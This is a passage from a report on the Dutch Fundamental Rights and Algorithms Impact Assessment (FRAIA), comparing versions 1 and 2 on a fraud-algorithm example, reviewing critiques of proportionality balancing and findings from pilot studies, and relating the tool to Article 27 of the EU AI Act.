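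Next, a lawyer examines existing law. Five questions cover the EU AI Act, data protection, equal treatment, any other relevant legislation, and court rulings with concrete criteria. The team grades the interference and considers suitability and necessity only where the law leaves a gap. The grades are now "serious", "medium" and "light", without colours.

Two questions in this open part can stop the assessment. The first is whether using the algorithm is reasonable given its expected effectiveness and the seriousness of the interference. The second is whether using it is reasonable given the need for the algorithm, the alternatives and any possible changes. If the answer to either is no, the team stops Part 4 and goes "back to the drawing board".

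The balancing now takes place in Part 5, which has three tasks. The team first lists the interests that the algorithm serves and those it harms, and considers how concrete and weighty they are. It also considers how likely the benefits are and whether the algorithm is necessary to obtain them. The team then writes its advice, which must explain whether and why the algorithm would strike a reasonable balance. Finally, it gives the responsible official or politician a list of the residual risks.

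Gerards and colleagues give the example of a large language model that was trained on data of unclear origin and may be biased. The official who accepts that risk usually does so on behalf of other people, who will bear the consequences if its output is unfair to them.

### The same algorithm under version 2

Data protection again goes to a DPIA. The team interrupts the FRAIA to complete it and then brings the main answers back.

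For discrimination, the lawyer first checks whether equal treatment legislation applies. This legislation doesn't always cover decisions that a government imposes unilaterally, such as fines, but its ban on discrimination by race or ethnicity extends to social security, so it probably covers the fraud algorithm. The lawyer would then apply the statutory conditions for justification, using court rulings and a framework for risk profiles by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

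If the law left the matter open, the team would grade the interference. Gerards and colleagues regard unequal treatment on a suspect ground as almost always serious, so the result would match the red given in version 1. But the algorithm could now fail before the final balance, because a team that thought the stigma too great for the expected gain could send the plan back at the suitability or necessity question.

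The right to a remedy would probably need no open questions either. Gerards and colleagues expect procedural legislation and case law to be enough in a similar case, an algorithm that helps to set fines.

Existing law might therefore settle the questions about all three rights, and the team could go straight to Part 5 without grading anything. Skipping the grading makes good use of the lawyer's knowledge and saves the team from reinventing rules that parliament or a court has already made. It also shows two weaknesses in how the FRAIA's parts connect.

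Part 5 refers back to the answers on seriousness, suitability and necessity. A team that has skipped those questions would have to work through them at the last minute or weigh the interests without the answers.

The other concerns an algorithm that fails the statutory test. Version 2 suggests recording an action point but does not explicitly instruct the team to stop, although it does so for the two drawing-board questions. A team could then continue to Part 5 with an unlawful profile and weigh it against the money it might save. The lawyer should end the assessment when the algorithm fails the test, because a favourable balance cannot make it lawful.

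### Weighing without a common unit

Critics of balancing argue that the two sides share no unit of measurement, so there is no rational answer to questions such as how much recovered benefit money would justify treating a group of innocent people as suspects. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality comparability and parity*, calls this family of objections the "problem of comparability" and argues that proportionality can survive it.

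In version 1 of the FRAIA, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations writes that hard, objective criteria for the weights are impossible. In version 2, Gerards and colleagues write that nobody can balance interests in a fully rational way, because it is hard to compare things as different as cost savings, privacy and environmental impact.

The article *How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* describes Alexy as the most prominent defender of balancing and discusses the "weight formula" he used to try to make it more rational. In its simplest form, the formula scores the harm to one principle and the importance of the competing principle each as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), then divides the first score by the second. A result above 1 favours the harmed principle.

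The fraud algorithm's red grade would count as 4. If fighting fraud is moderately important, the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the ban on discrimination prevails. If fighting fraud is as important as the harm is serious, the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a tie. The formula still requires people to judge both how serious the harm is and how important the objective is. Version 1 grades only the harm. It suggests ranking the objectives, which shows which one matters most but not whether any of them is important enough to outweigh the harm.

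Version 2 includes a question about how weighty the benefits are, but it refers users to the notes on seriousness for help. Those notes explain how close an aspect of a right is to its core and give no way to judge the weight of a cost saving. The guide has no notes on Part 5.

The FRAIA addresses the lack of a common unit for weighing harms and benefits by requiring the team to discuss its reasons and write them down. Many decisions don't need a common unit. For example, a small saving plainly cannot justify racial profiling. The approach is weaker in close cases, where two careful teams could record good reasons for opposite conclusions.

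*How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* argues that criticism of balancing has practical force only if convincing alternatives exist. It examines several, including forms of proportionality that leave out the balancing of values. Leaving out that step would have allowed the fraud algorithm in the FRAIA's own example.

### One grade steers the rest

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, criticise impact assessments for measuring severity with vague words such as "gravity" and "intensity", which are little more than synonyms for "severity". One of their examples is the Dutch FRAIA, which uses the word "seriousness".

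The criticism is partly unfair, because the cited page of version 1 sets out the two factors behind the grade. But it is right that version 1 gives no way to measure either factor. Neither factor includes the number of people affected, so an algorithm that wrongly flags ten families could receive the same grade as one that wrongly flags ten thousand.

Malgieri and Santos believe that assessors can measure degrees of interference. Staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference with private life, filming them there is worse, and filming them in their living room is worse still. They propose a catalogue of parameters covering effects on individuals, groups and society. More parameters would make it easier to see why two teams disagree, though someone would still have to decide how much each parameter counts.

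Another team might grade the fraud example yellow instead of green, arguing that a family cannot defend itself if it doesn't know why officials suspect it. The evidence would then have to meet a higher standard, and any remaining doubt about necessity could end the project.

Gerards and colleagues rely on the team's shared view, or "intersubjectivity", to settle the grade. Discussion can correct one person's blind spot, and a written explanation lets an outsider challenge the grade later. Neither helps much if the whole team has the same blind spot. The guidance on suspect grounds is a firmer safeguard because it sets the grade in advance for the most dangerous cases, but most other rights have no equivalent. When team members disagree, they could complete the later steps under both grades and see whether the outcome changes.

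### Cost and efficiency on the same scales

Efficiency could already count as an objective in version 1. In version 2, the team also weighs the organisation's own costs, alongside fundamental rights, environmental effects and personal interests that aren't legal rights. Gerards and colleagues see this breadth as an advantage because the team can consider everything that matters to the decision.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues instead that such assessments should start from rights and not weigh risks against benefits with economic interests on the same level. He notes that the EU AI Act leaves cost-effectiveness out of its criteria, but he still accepts the traditional balancing test. His objection is therefore to treating a budget saving as equal to a right, which applies directly to Part 5.

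*The Practical and Theoretical Problems with 'Balancing'* (van der Sloot, 2016) presents a more radical critique and analyses one judgment from each of the two European courts. Van der Sloot argues that balancing treats rights as interests in a utilitarian calculation rather than as duties that a government must respect, and could eventually make human rights frameworks redundant. The fraud example is some evidence against such a strong conclusion, since balancing was the step that protected the group. But the result might well have been different if the savings had been larger and the team had given them full weight.

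Case law can limit which justifications are weighed against a fundamental right. Malgieri and Santos cite the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the same court accepted only the fight against serious crime as a reason for retaining people's traffic and location data. A lawyer who finds such a ruling while working on Part 4 can exclude a weak justification before the balancing starts.

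A written record of the reasons would show that a team had let a saving outweigh a right, but it would not stop the team from doing so. It would be safer to reject any option that fails on rights and compare costs only among the rest. The drawing-board questions come close to this, but a team that skips them because the law seems clear does not weigh the harm for itself until Part 5, when it is already comparing that harm with the savings.

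## How the FRAIA has worked in practice and whether it is binding

By 2023, two years after the FRAIA came out, many public bodies had never heard of it. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations asked Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of technology advisers within the ministry, to guide volunteers through version 1 and collect their feedback.

### Fifteen pilot projects

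*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen projects. The university guided eight and the Gilde seven. Eight of the fifteen took place in municipalities, and the other participants included the Tax and Customs Administration, the military police and two provinces.

The organisers at first invited only municipalities to join the pilots. Too few applied, so they opened the pilots to other organisations, but still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations probably had no suitable algorithm or little internal support for examining one, and several could not spare the staff until 2024.

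Almost all participants brought an algorithm they had already built or were using. Their teams could check whether they had covered the risks, but they had already made many of the design choices.

The guides planned five hours per project, normally with one hour for Part 4. Some teams finished early, while others ran out of time. The Gilde wanted to examine issues such as data quality in more depth, but the university thought the organisation should do that on its own. In its intake form, the Gilde warned that the pilot would not produce a full, in-depth FRAIA. The pilots are therefore better evidence about the discussions than about the resulting assessments.

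Participants liked the discussions. Those who arrived sceptical were "always positively surprised", and many valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their decisions. Giulia Bössenecker of the Gilde said in an interview (Government of the Netherlands, *FRAIA in Action*) that staff from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields.

They also found the process slow and hard to schedule. Many organisations thought everyone on version 1's list of roles had to attend, and sessions ranged from three to twenty people. In the largest groups, a few people did the talking and others did not know why they were there. Very small groups had nobody to ask critical questions. Outside developers helped explain how their algorithms worked, but several said they would have to charge the client for the extra time.

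Most organisations found some questions unclear, and several could not tell when an answer was good enough. Straatman and colleagues also worry about box-ticking, because staff who must complete a FRAIA before their organisation may use an algorithm have a reason to write whatever gets the project approved. They want teams to treat a finding of disproportionate harm as a reason to revise or stop the project, but not a favourable finding as permission to go ahead.

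A few algorithms affected no fundamental right but raised ethical problems serious enough that the team reported them to the people in charge. The FRAIA does not reliably catch such problems, so the facilitator had to leave room to discuss them.

### Advice for facilitators

A good facilitator keeps the discussion moving, cuts it off when necessary and asks basic questions about things the team takes for granted. This is easier for someone with no stake in the project. Straatman said in the interview that the facilitator can come from inside the organisation, but should not be the project manager.

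Straatman and colleagues recommend meeting in person, because online participants struggled to join the discussion, and leaving a week or two between sessions. They suggest a shared government pool of facilitators for small municipalities, which have too few high-risk algorithms to justify training their own. In some pilots, the facilitators also prepared Part 4 in advance so that the group would identify the right fundamental rights.

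A 2025 article by Muis, Straatman and Bart Kamphorst in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* draws on the same fifteen projects and gives recommendations to practitioners. According to Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School* (2025), it also calls for an informal FRAIA community where organisations can exchange practical advice.

### Ten completed assessments

The university did not normally see the forms its pilot teams completed. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, read ten completed version 1 assessments from five public organisations. These covered algorithms from simple decision trees to generative AI and, with 57 questions each, contained 570 answers. The researchers also read six privacy assessments and interviewed the organisations.

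A "complete" rating meant that the answer covered every element of the question with reasons a reader could follow. A "sufficient" answer mentioned the main elements without clear support, and an "incomplete" one was missing, irrelevant or too vague. "Other" mostly meant the text was unreadable, because some organisations had saved the form in a way that cut off long answers.

| Part of version 1 | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
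|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

These percentages imply that about 170 of the 570 answers were incomplete. The scoring was fairly generous, because a team could get credit for information that appeared only in its privacy assessment.

Four of the ten assessments behind this average were of high quality, with full and reasoned answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

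Some of the gaps were in answers that the rest of the assessment depends on. In three assessments, Blijden and colleagues could not tell what problem the algorithm was meant to solve. Four did not adequately explain the legal basis, though the researchers note that version 1 does not make clear exactly when an algorithm needs one or what would be sufficient. Six did not explain who would be responsible after the algorithm was finished.

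Other answers missed the point of the question. Teams often answered questions about bias or representativeness by writing about data quality, as if good data could not be biased. Some explained who checked the data when asked how good the data were. Several answered the question about openness with "very open". A common communication plan was to publish the algorithm in the government's Algorithm Register.

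### Where the rights assessment went wrong

Every organisation found Part 4 the hardest, and quality varied most there. The best teams named each right and the relevant legal provision, and considered the algorithm from the perspective of the person it affected. They backed claims of effectiveness with evidence and looked at alternatives, including some without technology.

Weaker teams sometimes argued only that the algorithm improved on the old way of working. That does not establish suitability, because an algorithm can improve on a bad method and still fail to achieve the objective. Necessity was the step they most often left incomplete, usually because they had not examined alternatives or safeguards. Teams that had not said which rights were affected or how seriously had no sound basis for the final balancing.

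Teams also tended to write from the organisation's viewpoint. In answer to version 1's questions about effects on citizens, they often described effects on their own work. In the sessions on Part 4, people argued from their own positions and sometimes moved quickly to discussing the rights that the algorithm might help. The mix of disciplines that worked reasonably well in the earlier parts was less useful here, because the participants did not necessarily include anyone who knew much about human rights or about being affected by an algorithm.

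A lack of expertise probably explains much of this. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford specialist outside advice. Their privacy assessments were consistently better, ranging from reasonable to excellent. Data protection authorities publish guidance on how to do privacy assessments, but the organisations had little guidance on what a good answer in Part 4 looks like.

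Four of the five organisations had appointed a facilitator, but this person mainly kept the sessions running. Blijden and colleagues could not always link the amount of guidance to the quality of the form. They recommend guidelines and model answers, especially for areas such as fraud and education.

### How far to trust the two studies

Both studies relied on volunteers. The ministry approached dozens of organisations for the evaluation, but only five provided assessments, possibly those most interested in the subject or most confident in their work. FRAIAs elsewhere could well be worse, though ten cases are too few to show by how much. Blijden and colleagues also checked only whether each answer fitted the question and the rest of the document, so a team could describe its algorithm wrongly and still receive full marks.

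The ministry commissioned both studies, but they are not equally independent. Muis and Straatman also worked on the FRAIA, while the Gilde belongs to the ministry. Participants gave their feedback to the organisations that had guided them, which may have made them more polite.

The makers also had an interest in the FRAIA's success. The university offers a course for people who want to train others in it, and Straatman said in the interview that the team would like it to become a European standard. Schäfer and Muis presented the tool at a political group's event while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, according to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*. There was little reason to exaggerate the complaints in the pilot report, so they are more persuasive than the praise.

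Hooghiemstra & Partners had no part in designing the FRAIA, and the ministry did not see the assessments. The firm based its criticism of the written answers on documents, but it based its more favourable conclusion, that the FRAIA started an ethical discussion in all the organisations, on what those organisations said in interviews. The interview questions included whether a FRAIA had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm. The published findings do not include an answer, which would have been one of the best indications of whether the discussions changed anything.

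### What version 2 fixed

The ministry published version 2 after Blijden and colleagues had finished their draft, so their evaluation does not cover it. Version 2 responds to many of the same complaints, because users had already raised them in the pilots.

| Complaint about version 1 | Version 2 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too long and repetitive | Separate guide, shorter Part 2 | More numbered questions overall |
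| Confusing list of participants | One table of roles and a small core team | Organisations still have to find the experts |
| No list of follow-up actions | Action points, each with a named owner | Someone must see that they happen |
| Unclear when to use the FRAIA | A definition of the algorithms it covers | No quick scan |
| Unclear when an answer suffices | More explanation | No standard for a sufficient answer |
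| Answers centred on the organisation | Questions on affected groups, their risks and their say | Citizens need not take part |

Gerards and colleagues now aim the FRAIA at high-risk AI systems and "impactful" algorithms. An algorithm is impactful if it has direct legal effects on people or organisations, or influences how the government categorises a person or group. These criteria help, but both studies recommended a short preliminary test. Rotterdam already uses one for every algorithm and requires sign-off on the FRAIA results.

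Version 2 also gives more help with judging how serious an interference with a right is, a criterion Malgieri and Santos had criticised as vague. The team can ask how much of the right would be left, whether the algorithm would cause lasting damage, and how easily someone could correct its output.

Citizen involvement has improved least. The guide refers teams to the engagement process from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI, but a team can still finish without speaking to anyone outside the organisation. The brainstorm in Version 2 also explicitly includes the question of which rights the algorithm could protect. That question is fair, but it may strengthen some teams' habit of dwelling on benefits.

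The instructions also contain a small editing error, listing section 4.6 among the most important in Part 4, which ends at 4.5. More seriously, Gerards and colleagues tell organisations that they need not revise assessments completed under version 1. Six of the ten assessments in the evaluation had substantial gaps, so organisations would do well to check their old ones anyway.

### From parliamentary motions to a recommendation

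In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives adopted a motion to make FRAIAs compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. In 2023 it asked central government to enter all its high-risk algorithms in the Algorithm Register, a public database, and to carry out a FRAIA for each. That year the government also promised the Senate that public bodies would conduct, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI.

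A motion expresses the House's wishes but does not change the law. The cabinet answered that all new high-risk AI and algorithms developed by the government must undergo a human rights assessment. This was a policy commitment and did not require the FRAIA specifically. In a letter to the Senate, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), the state secretary for digitalisation said that central government could use the FRAIA "or a comparable instrument". The ministry recommends the FRAIA and encourages organisations to publish the results in the register. It was also exploring a more binding duty for certain types of algorithm, and the state secretary promised the Senate an answer before the end of 2026.

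In its position paper *Inbreng voor de deskundigenbijeenkomst Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2026), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) pointed out that the FRAIA was still optional. It said the AI Act would not fill this gap, because the Act covers only high-risk systems and lets public bodies choose the form of their assessment. The institute asked for one compulsory instrument for all kinds of AI and algorithms in government.

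A legal duty to carry out a FRAIA would cover organisations that never do one voluntarily. It would also produce many more assessments from teams with less interest in doing them, and even the volunteers often did them badly. Unless someone with the relevant expertise reads the results, a duty could mostly increase the box-ticking that worried the pilot facilitators. Blijden and colleagues also doubt that every algorithm needs a FRAIA, for example when an algorithm applies simple statutory rules and parliament has already considered in detail how those rules affect rights.

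### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act is binding. It requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk AI system. As adopted in 2024, it also covers any company that uses such a system to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance.

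The article lists six elements. Version 2 marks the questions that relate to it, and the closest matches in content are these.

| Required by Article 27 | Version 2 questions |
|---|---|
| The process in which the organisation will use the system | 3.1.1 |
| The period and frequency of use | 3.1.2 and 3.1.3 |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | 3.5.1 |
| The specific risks of harm to them | 3.5.2 |
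| Human oversight | 3.2.1 to 3.2.4 |
| Measures if the risks occur, including internal governance and complaints | 3.4.1 to 3.4.3 |

All the matches are in Part 3, the part that teams in the 2026 evaluation completed best. The question about the period of use was the only one that every team answered fully. But answers about the effects on citizens, which matter most to a rights assessment, were among the weakest in that part.

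The FRAIA goes further than this list, with questions about the legal basis, data quality, whether the algorithm works, whether a less harmful alternative exists, and whether the benefits justify the harm. An organisation could describe all six elements on the list without deciding whether it should use the system. The FRAIA also covers algorithms that are not high-risk or not AI. However, the Act as adopted requires the organisation to report its results to the market surveillance authority, and the version 2 questionnaire has no step for that.

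The duties in Article 27 should apply from 2 December 2027. Many Dutch documents, including the evaluation, give the old date of August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, whereas Article 27 concerns systems that are high-risk because of their use, for instance in deciding on benefits.

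### The EU template and the privacy assessment

The EU's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire for Article 27. Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, a policy annex from the first half of 2026, says the ministry was still waiting for the template and expected it around the middle of the year. Version 2 therefore had to be written without knowing what the template would look like.

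Many organisations will also need a DPIA for the same algorithm. Most pilot participants found it redundant to do both, and those in the evaluation complained that they often had to give nearly the same information in slightly different ways. Teams sometimes answered in one document and left the other blank. The organisations in the evaluation disagreed about merging the two. A single assessment would save work, but the other rights could easily get less attention than privacy, which organisations already know best.

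The ministry is updating its 2023 guidance on doing a FRAIA and a DPIA together. It is also developing an online FRAIA form, which it will integrate with the DPIA form and the EU template where possible.
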